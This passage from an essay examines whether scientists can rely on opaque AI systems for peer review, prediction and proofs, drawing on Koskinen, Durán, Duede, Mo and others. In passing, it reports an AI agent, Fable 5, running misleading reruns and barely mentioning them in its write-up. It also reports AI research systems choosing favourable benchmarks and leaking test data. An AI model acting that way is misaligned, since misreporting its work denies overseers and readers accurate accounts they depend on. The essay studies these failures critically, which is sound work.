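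Lee's main example is a set of models that predict whether a study will replicate. The developers trained them on 96 psychology studies that other teams had repeated, and counted a study as replicated if the repeating team said so, which was true of 39% of them. But when researchers pooled the old and new data for each study, 68% of the original findings held up. A repeat with few participants can find an effect of the same size without reaching statistical significance, and such a "failure" supports the original claim. The developers said their models predict "replicability" and could improve confidence in findings. Lee objects that a model can predict the teams' verdicts well without being a good guide to how much confidence a claim deserves.

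Agents4Science may have generalised too far in a similar way. Its organisers adjusted the AI reviewers' instructions so that their scores matched human scores from ICLR, a machine learning conference, as closely as possible. They then used the reviewers on papers in biology, medicine and economics as well, although matching ICLR scores does not show that a model can judge papers in those fields.

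A model may also be reliable for only part of a referee's job. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) used GPT-4o to rate papers from two finance meetings. Its ratings of correctness and exposition helped predict which papers leading journals would publish, but its ratings of originality and significance did not improve the prediction. In written comments about the AI reviews at AAAI, the most common complaint was poor judgement of novelty and significance.

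Lee proposes a norm, Critically Engaged Pragmatism, under which scientific communities examine what such tools are for and how reliable they are for each purpose. She relies on Longino's norms to settle disagreements, so those who design or use a tool have to respond to criticism of it. The debate over King and Worthington's results shows why the purpose matters. Their study compared reviews meant to help authors revise, but did not measure whether the revised papers were better. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI can help to improve papers but argues that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor and human reviewers the editor trusts.

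Lee's norm adds work for scientists who already have too little time for refereeing. The work seems worthwhile, since a field can test a tool on a few hundred papers with planted flaws and then use it on thousands. But the field has to repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model. Lee also acknowledges that scientists can rewrite the instructions for a closed commercial model but not the model itself, so they depend on its developer to fix some of the faults they find.

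### Monocultures

Even a tool that suits its purpose could do harm if everyone used it. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned of scientific monocultures. A farm with a single crop may be very productive, but one disease can destroy the whole harvest. Messeri and Crockett fear that scientists will favour the questions and methods that AI handles well, and that AI tools will replace people with different backgrounds while appearing neutral. Criticism would then lose much of the value Longino sees in it, because referees who rely on similar models may share the same hidden assumptions.

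Some evidence suggests that AI reviews are already rather uniform. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, 21% of which a detector had classified as AI-generated. The reviews classified as AI-generated were slightly more alike across different papers than the rest. In a separate test on 60 papers, the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no phrase appeared in even 1% of the human reviews. Stock phrases may be harmless, but AI reviews of the same paper were also more alike than human ones, and the gap grew when the team compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions.

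The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Human scores are noisy, which limits how well anything can match them, but the AI reviewers were clearly responding to something that the human reviewers valued less. Part of it was probably style. When Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers in response to an AI review, the AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average, although the research was the same. The rewritten papers also became more alike. If journals relied on AI scores, authors would have a good reason to rewrite their papers this way, which could make the papers as uniform as the reviews.

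AAAI reduced these risks by keeping all its human reviewers and leaving scores out of the AI reviews. Only 14% of the reviewers and committee members who answered the survey said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

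## Can a community accept what no accountable person understands?

An editor who doubts a human referee's report can ask the referee to defend it, and may stop inviting a referee who is often careless. An AI referee has no reputation to lose. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Some think science depends on people who can answer for what they tell one another. Others think a well-tested system is good enough. Still others object that even a correct result falls short if nobody understands it.

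### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen starts from Hardwig's account of dependence, in which a scientist uses a colleague's work without being able to check it. She argues that this is acceptable only if the scientist can trust the colleague, and by trust she means more than relying on something to work. A colleague who invents data betrays the rest of the team in a way that a broken rope does not betray a climber. Scientists also have to trust one another's value judgements, such as which risks of error to accept. Training, peer review and good records give them grounds for this trust.

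Instruments fit this account as long as somebody understands them. A biologist who cannot explain how her microscope works trusts the people who designed it. But even the developers of an opaque AI system cannot follow how it reaches its results. The philosopher Boge and his colleague Paul Grünke call such a process "fundamentally opaque", meaning that no one can know everything relevant about it.

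The table sets out the premises in order, with the replies that reject them.

| Premise | Reply that rejects it |
|---|---|
| Scientists depend on work that they cannot check | None |
| This is acceptable only if they can trust whoever did the work | Tests of reliability, or automatic records, can replace trust |
| Scientists can trust only those they can hold to account, which excludes AI systems | Future AI systems might be accountable |
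| Nobody can answer for a system's results without understanding the system | Developers can answer for systems they do not fully understand, and good reasons for a result need not describe how the system reached it |
| Nobody fully understands an opaque AI system | None |
| Scientists use such systems to justify claims | AI often only suggests a claim, which people then justify in another way |

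Koskinen concludes that the usual philosophical account of science, in which research depends on trust between accountable people, does not fit what scientists now do. She does not conclude that scientists should stop using AI.

### When AI only suggests the claim

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede 2022) argues that philosophers are too pessimistic about opaque AI because they have not looked at how scientists use it. The AI often leads scientists to an idea that they then justify by other means. Koskinen agrees that opacity is harmless in such cases.

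*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) gives an example from DeepMind's work with mathematicians on knots. Neural networks found patterns that suggested conjectures, which the mathematicians then proved. Nobody needed to know how the networks had found the patterns. The Riemann proof is similar, since Claude's reasoning belongs to the discovery and the Lean code to the justification. The kernel that checked the code also meets Koskinen's condition for instruments, because Lean's developers understand it well enough to find and fix its bugs. Her argument therefore does not count against the theorem.

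AlphaFold is a harder case. Researchers at Berkeley Lab recommend treating its predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" that scientists should confirm by experiment, partly because the same amino acid sequence can form more than one crystal structure. If biologists always did this, AlphaFold would be used only for discovery. But Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, points out that they mostly accept the predictions without confirming them and build further models on them, for instance in drug discovery, where experiments come much later. The database holds far too many predictions for biologists to confirm them all. Zakharova accepts that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, and therefore that scientific knowledge can be strongly opaque.

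### Reliability instead of trust

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, reject the premise that scientists need trust to depend on an opaque process. They begin with mathematicians, who cannot examine every whole number but can still prove statements about all of them, using methods such as induction. Scientists likewise cannot follow every step of a large computer simulation, so they need some way to judge it from outside.

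Their view, computational reliabilism, is that scientists may believe a simulation's results if they can show that it consistently produces reliable ones. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for this:

- Verification and validation check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world.
- Robustness analysis tests whether a result survives changes to the model.
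- A history of use shows where similar methods have succeeded and failed.
- Experts can judge whether the model suits the problem.

Each source must itself be reliable, so a careless test gives no support. Duran (2023) applies the approach to machine learning in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, with AlphaFold among the examples.

Koskinen objects that Durán and Formanek leave out responsibility. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, assigns it to the people who run the tests, arguing that scientists can rely on AlphaFold 2 if trustworthy researchers have properly established its reliability for the use in question. The assessors at CASP, the blind test of structure prediction, fit this description well, because they could take responsibility for the scoring even though they could not explain the network.

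Ortmann's reply depends heavily on the words "for the use in question". AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% of ligands correctly on the viral protein Mac1. Mo cites another study, of 74 structures from a large family of cell-membrane receptors, in which the model captured the receptors' overall shape but often misplaced the ligands. So a chemist working on one of these receptors should not rely on the Mac1 figure.

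In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (2022), Duede argues that a track record alone can never justify relying on a deep learning model, because two models with the same test score can behave very differently in use. Suppose a test has 1,000 proteins, of which 20 change shape when a drug binds. One model gets 95% of both kinds right. The other gets all 20 shape-changers wrong but 950 of the remaining 980 right, so it also scores 95%. If half the proteins in a drug company's project change shape, the first model will still be right 95% of the time, but the second only about 48%. Scoring the 20 proteins separately would reveal the difference in this example, but in practice scientists may not know which unusual cases to look for.

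Duede then asks whether scientists could rely on such a model as they rely on an instrument. A Geiger counter works because radiation frees electrons in a gas, which free more electrons until the charge is large enough to measure. Galileo could improve his telescopes without knowing the optics behind them, because a physical process still connected the image to the planet. No such process connects a neural network's output to the protein it describes. A simulation lacks this connection too, but scientists know the principles that its program applies. With a neural network, they know the arithmetic but not what principles it applies, if any.

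Duede also doesn't think scientists can treat the model as an expert. A physicist can reasonably take a mathematician's word for a theorem because other mathematicians can examine the proof. Even if a neural network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them.

Duede still believes scientists can be justified in relying on these models, but thinks the grounds are new to philosophy. The most promising ones come from experimenting on the model, much as scientists experiment on nature. Masters and colleagues did this when they altered the binding sites of proteins to see whether AlphaFold 3's predictions would change. Critics can do such experiments only if they can run the model as often as they like.

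Part of the disagreement over trust is about words. *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025) defends the view that people can appropriately trust an AI system they cannot explain if they have sound evidence from its past performance. *Foundation models for research* (Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven, 2025) argues for keeping the word "trust" for people and organisations and speaking only of "reliance" on AI, so that it stays clear who is responsible. Someone could hold either view and still ask for the same tests of an AI system.

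### Answering for a system without understanding it

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, argues that people can take responsibility for a system without fully understanding it. Parents are usually liable for damage their three-year-old causes, even though they do not know how the child's brain produced the behaviour. Scientists do not fully understand their own minds either, so on Koskinen's standard they could not take responsibility even for their own work. Peters proposes that developers can take responsibility for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. He adds that Koskinen's stricter standard might give AI companies an excuse to avoid responsibility for their products.

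The comparison with parents shows that people can be liable for what they do not understand, but not that others should believe what the child says. Paying for a broken window does not make the child's account of how it broke reliable. To vouch for a scientific result, a person needs evidence for it as well as a willingness to take the blame.

The A-Lab team had such evidence. Its members could refit the X-ray patterns by hand, so they did not have to explain how their neural network had identified each compound, and they eventually corrected their paper. This supports Peters's weaker standard, at least where people have measurements they can interpret without the AI. But the correction took more than two years, so having someone accountable for a claim does not guarantee a prompt correction.

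### Reasons that other people can challenge

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, consider the worry that an AI system's explanation may be a plausible story that has little to do with how the system reached its answer. They reply that human scientists cannot reliably observe their own reasoning either. In their view, explanations serve a "social function", which is to let colleagues assess a claim, find where they disagree with it, and build on it.

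Koskinen accepts much of this. She writes that a claim's justification need not resemble the thinking that led to it, but must be public so that others can examine it. She questions whether a claim from an opaque AI system always has such a justification.

AlphaFold supplies confidence scores with its predicted protein structures, but no argument that a biologist could dispute. By contrast, Terence Tao and Arno van den Essen explained the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture without knowing how Claude had found it, and their explanations are no worse for that. An explanation can therefore serve its social function without accurately recounting how the result was found, but not if it omits facts that a critic would need, such as the reruns that Claude Fable 5 barely mentioned in its write-up for Epoch AI.

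Singer and Garzino Demo expect teams of AI agents to challenge one another, so that the transcript of their debate becomes the explanation. They think asking one model to play devil's advocate is not enough, because the critic will generally have the same gaps in its training data as the model it criticises. By this standard, the debates inside Google's AI co-scientist are not independent criticism, since all its agents run on Gemini.

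They would rather combine models with different training data and, ideally, fundamentally different designs. Pairing existing models from different families hardly reduced the share of false statements that both accepted. But those models probably all had similar designs, so this is only weak evidence against combining fundamentally different ones.

### Records in place of reputation

Mo asks why scientists accept explanations from people, whose minds are also opaque. She answers that people who give unreliable explanations lose their reputations, that the community can exclude people for misconduct, and that colleagues can question them. AI agents have no reputation and face no penalties, and their answers to questions may not reflect how they reached a result. Mo therefore proposes recording their work automatically, as a "technical substitute for social accountability".

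Under this proposal, software would log an agent's prompts, outputs and decisions as it worked, and link each conclusion to the data and analyses behind it. If a dataset turned out to be faulty, the software would flag everything that depended on it. People would review the most important claims in full and check random samples of the rest.

Mo cites a study by Ziming Luo and colleagues that supports keeping such records. They examined two open-source AI research systems and found faults such as choosing favourable benchmarks and letting test data leak into training. Readers could easily miss these faults in the finished papers, and Luo's team needed the logs and code to detect them.

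Reviewers who check only a sample can miss every error. Mo imagines a laboratory whose AI system suggests 10,000 compounds, 1% of them because of quirks in the data rather than real biology. If reviewers check 100 compounds at random, the chance that they miss all the bad ones is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Checking 300 lowers it to about 5%. Finding one bad compound does not identify the others, although the links in the record might lead reviewers to those with the same cause.

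A record also does not deter an agent as the risk of disgrace deters a person. Fable 5 continued its misleading reruns although its transcript recorded them, and Epoch's staff had no way to penalise it. Somebody else has to bear the consequences, and Mo accepts this: "AI may contribute, but humans remain accountable." Her proposal is therefore closer to Koskinen's position than it first appears, because it replaces trust in the agent's honesty but keeps a person who answers for the work.

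Mo acknowledges that logging costs money, raises privacy problems and could burden small research groups. She also warns that AI systems cannot take over all the checking, because someone would then have to check the checkers, and so on until a person makes a judgement. In mathematics this chain of checks can be short, because it can end with a small program that people understand.

### Proofs that nobody has followed

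Mathematicians faced a version of this problem with Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four-colour theorem. In a 1979 paper, Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting such a proof meant changing the idea of proof, because mathematicians now had to rely on a computer much as scientists rely on an experiment. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) describes the debate as being over whether anyone had proved the theorem or merely shown it to be true.

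Durán and Formanek's account of opacity suggests one way to defend computer proofs. They say that someone who understands a half-adder (a small circuit that adds two binary digits) may treat its operation as a single step. By the same reasoning, a mathematician who understands Lean's kernel might treat its check of a long proof as a single step. She would then have a good reason to believe the theorem, though she would still not know why it is true.

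According to Heidari and Mohseni, mathematicians came to accept Appel and Haken's four-colour proof partly because people had designed its overall strategy and could understand both the strategy and the program. With the Riemann proof, people understood the kernel, but even Levent Alpöge had not mastered large parts of the argument. The community therefore accepted the Riemann proof with less understanding of its strategy than it had of the four-colour proof's.

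In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede think this leaves out something essential. They argue that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable, meaning that mathematicians can grasp the ideas in them and pass them on. In principle, a reader can check such a proof "without having to trust anyone else". They admit that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. The usual defence is that a mathematician could turn any such proof into a formal one, which makes formal proofs look like the ideal. Now that AI systems produce formal proofs in bulk, De Toffoli and Duede suggest that mathematicians may want a different ideal.

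The Riemann proof is shareable in a weaker sense. Anyone with a large enough computer can download it and check it without taking Alpöge's word. But running a checker does not teach people the ideas, and for some weeks hardly anyone could have explained the argument to a colleague. If a proof has to provide understanding, the release of 20 November was not yet a complete proof.

It may be better to treat correctness and understanding as separate goods that can arrive at different times. Mathematicians verified both the Jacobian counterexample and the Riemann proof within about a day, and explanations followed, although people will need much longer to absorb the Riemann argument. Calling the proof "empty" overlooks the thousands of results that assumed the hypothesis and immediately became theorems, as well as the work on readable accounts, which people began because they already knew the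 theorem was true.

Doctors have long accepted treatments before understanding how they work. Heidari and Mohseni mention that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and still lack one for lithium. They propose that papers label AI-found results as "verified" or "understood", and state when an argument depends on a result that nobody understands. Funders would pay for work to understand these results, starting with those whose failure would do the most damage or on which many others depend.

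The danger is that mathematicians may never catch up with the results AI systems produce. OpenAI's October release included about 300 results with formal proofs. If mathematicians came to understand 50 of them a year, that release alone would take about six years, and AI systems would produce more in the meantime. Labels would show the size of the backlog but would not reduce it.

### Could an AI system become a member of the community?

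Another way to deal with Koskinen's problem would be to count the AI system and its user as one agent. Koskinen considers a proposal along these lines by the philosopher Andy Clark, who thinks a tool can become part of a person's mind. People rely on their own memories without monitoring how memory works, so perhaps a scientist can rely on a familiar AI system in the same way.

She doubts that this works in science. Historians, for example, do not accept recollections as evidence without question. Other philosophers, Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard, require the human to be able to notice when something goes wrong. Koskinen points out that a scientist would probably notice if an image classifier mistook a seagull for a toaster, but could easily miss a subtler error. Alpöge and Claude would fail this test as a pair, because Alpöge could not have spotted a subtle error in 17 million lines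 of code. He relied on Lean's kernel to catch such errors.

Heidari and Mohseni ask whether AI systems could become members of the scientific community. They point out that communities decide whom to admit and whom to hold responsible, and have changed their minds about both before. At present, AI systems do not answer to professional norms, and scientists cannot sanction them as they would a colleague. Heidari and Mohseni think it would be hard to deny membership to future systems that could take part in the practices by which scientists answer for their claims.

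Even so, they argue, an AI system's understanding would not replace human understanding. They hold that one indispensable aim of science is for people to understand the world, so that they can decide together what to do in it. If only machines understood a result, people could use it but not contest it. They also could not check whether the machines were still reliable, or still served human ends, without asking the machines.

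Their paper is an example of how people and AI systems currently divide this work. According to its disclosure statement, Claude drafted the passage on AI membership from points Heidari supplied, and Heidari then edited it. Heidari and Mohseni signed the paper, and critics will expect them, not Claude, to defend it.

An AI system can contribute a useful criticism without being a member of the scientific community. Ravi Vakil could judge the AI-assisted objections to Alessandro Masullo's draft by checking them against the draft, whether or not the models had reputations. Membership matters more when a system approves a paper, because an editor cannot check an approval without repeating much of the review. Membership also matters for Longino's norm of uptake, because a model can reply to any criticism but faces no consequences if the reply is bad.

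### Disagreements about facts and about aims

Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but gives no reasons. If people could confirm that such a system never made mistakes, Durán, Formanek and Ortmann would have no grounds for withholding belief, and there would be few errors for Mo's logs to record. Real systems do make mistakes, so the disputes about reliability and records are largely factual. Scientists can measure how well a test score carries over to unfamiliar proteins, how often agents leave damaging runs out of their reports, and how many errors different models share. These measurements will vary between fields and change as models improve.

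De Toffoli and Duede could still complain that the oracle's proofs, however accurate, taught nobody anything. Heidari and Mohseni would use its answers, but they think a world that relied on it would have lost something science exists to provide. No experiment can show whether they are right, because the dispute is about what people should want from science. Someone who values science mainly for cures and predictions will want to spend less on explaining results that already work. Heidari and Mohseni concede that the money spent on these explanations could have paid for new discoveries. They would even let researchers put off understanding in an emergency, provided the public or its representatives decided this democratically and openly.

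Koskinen and her critics disagree partly about the factual question of whether anybody understands a particular AI system, and researchers who study the insides of these models may change the answer. They also disagree about whether scientists owe it to their colleagues to understand a system before vouching for its results, which better models will not settle.
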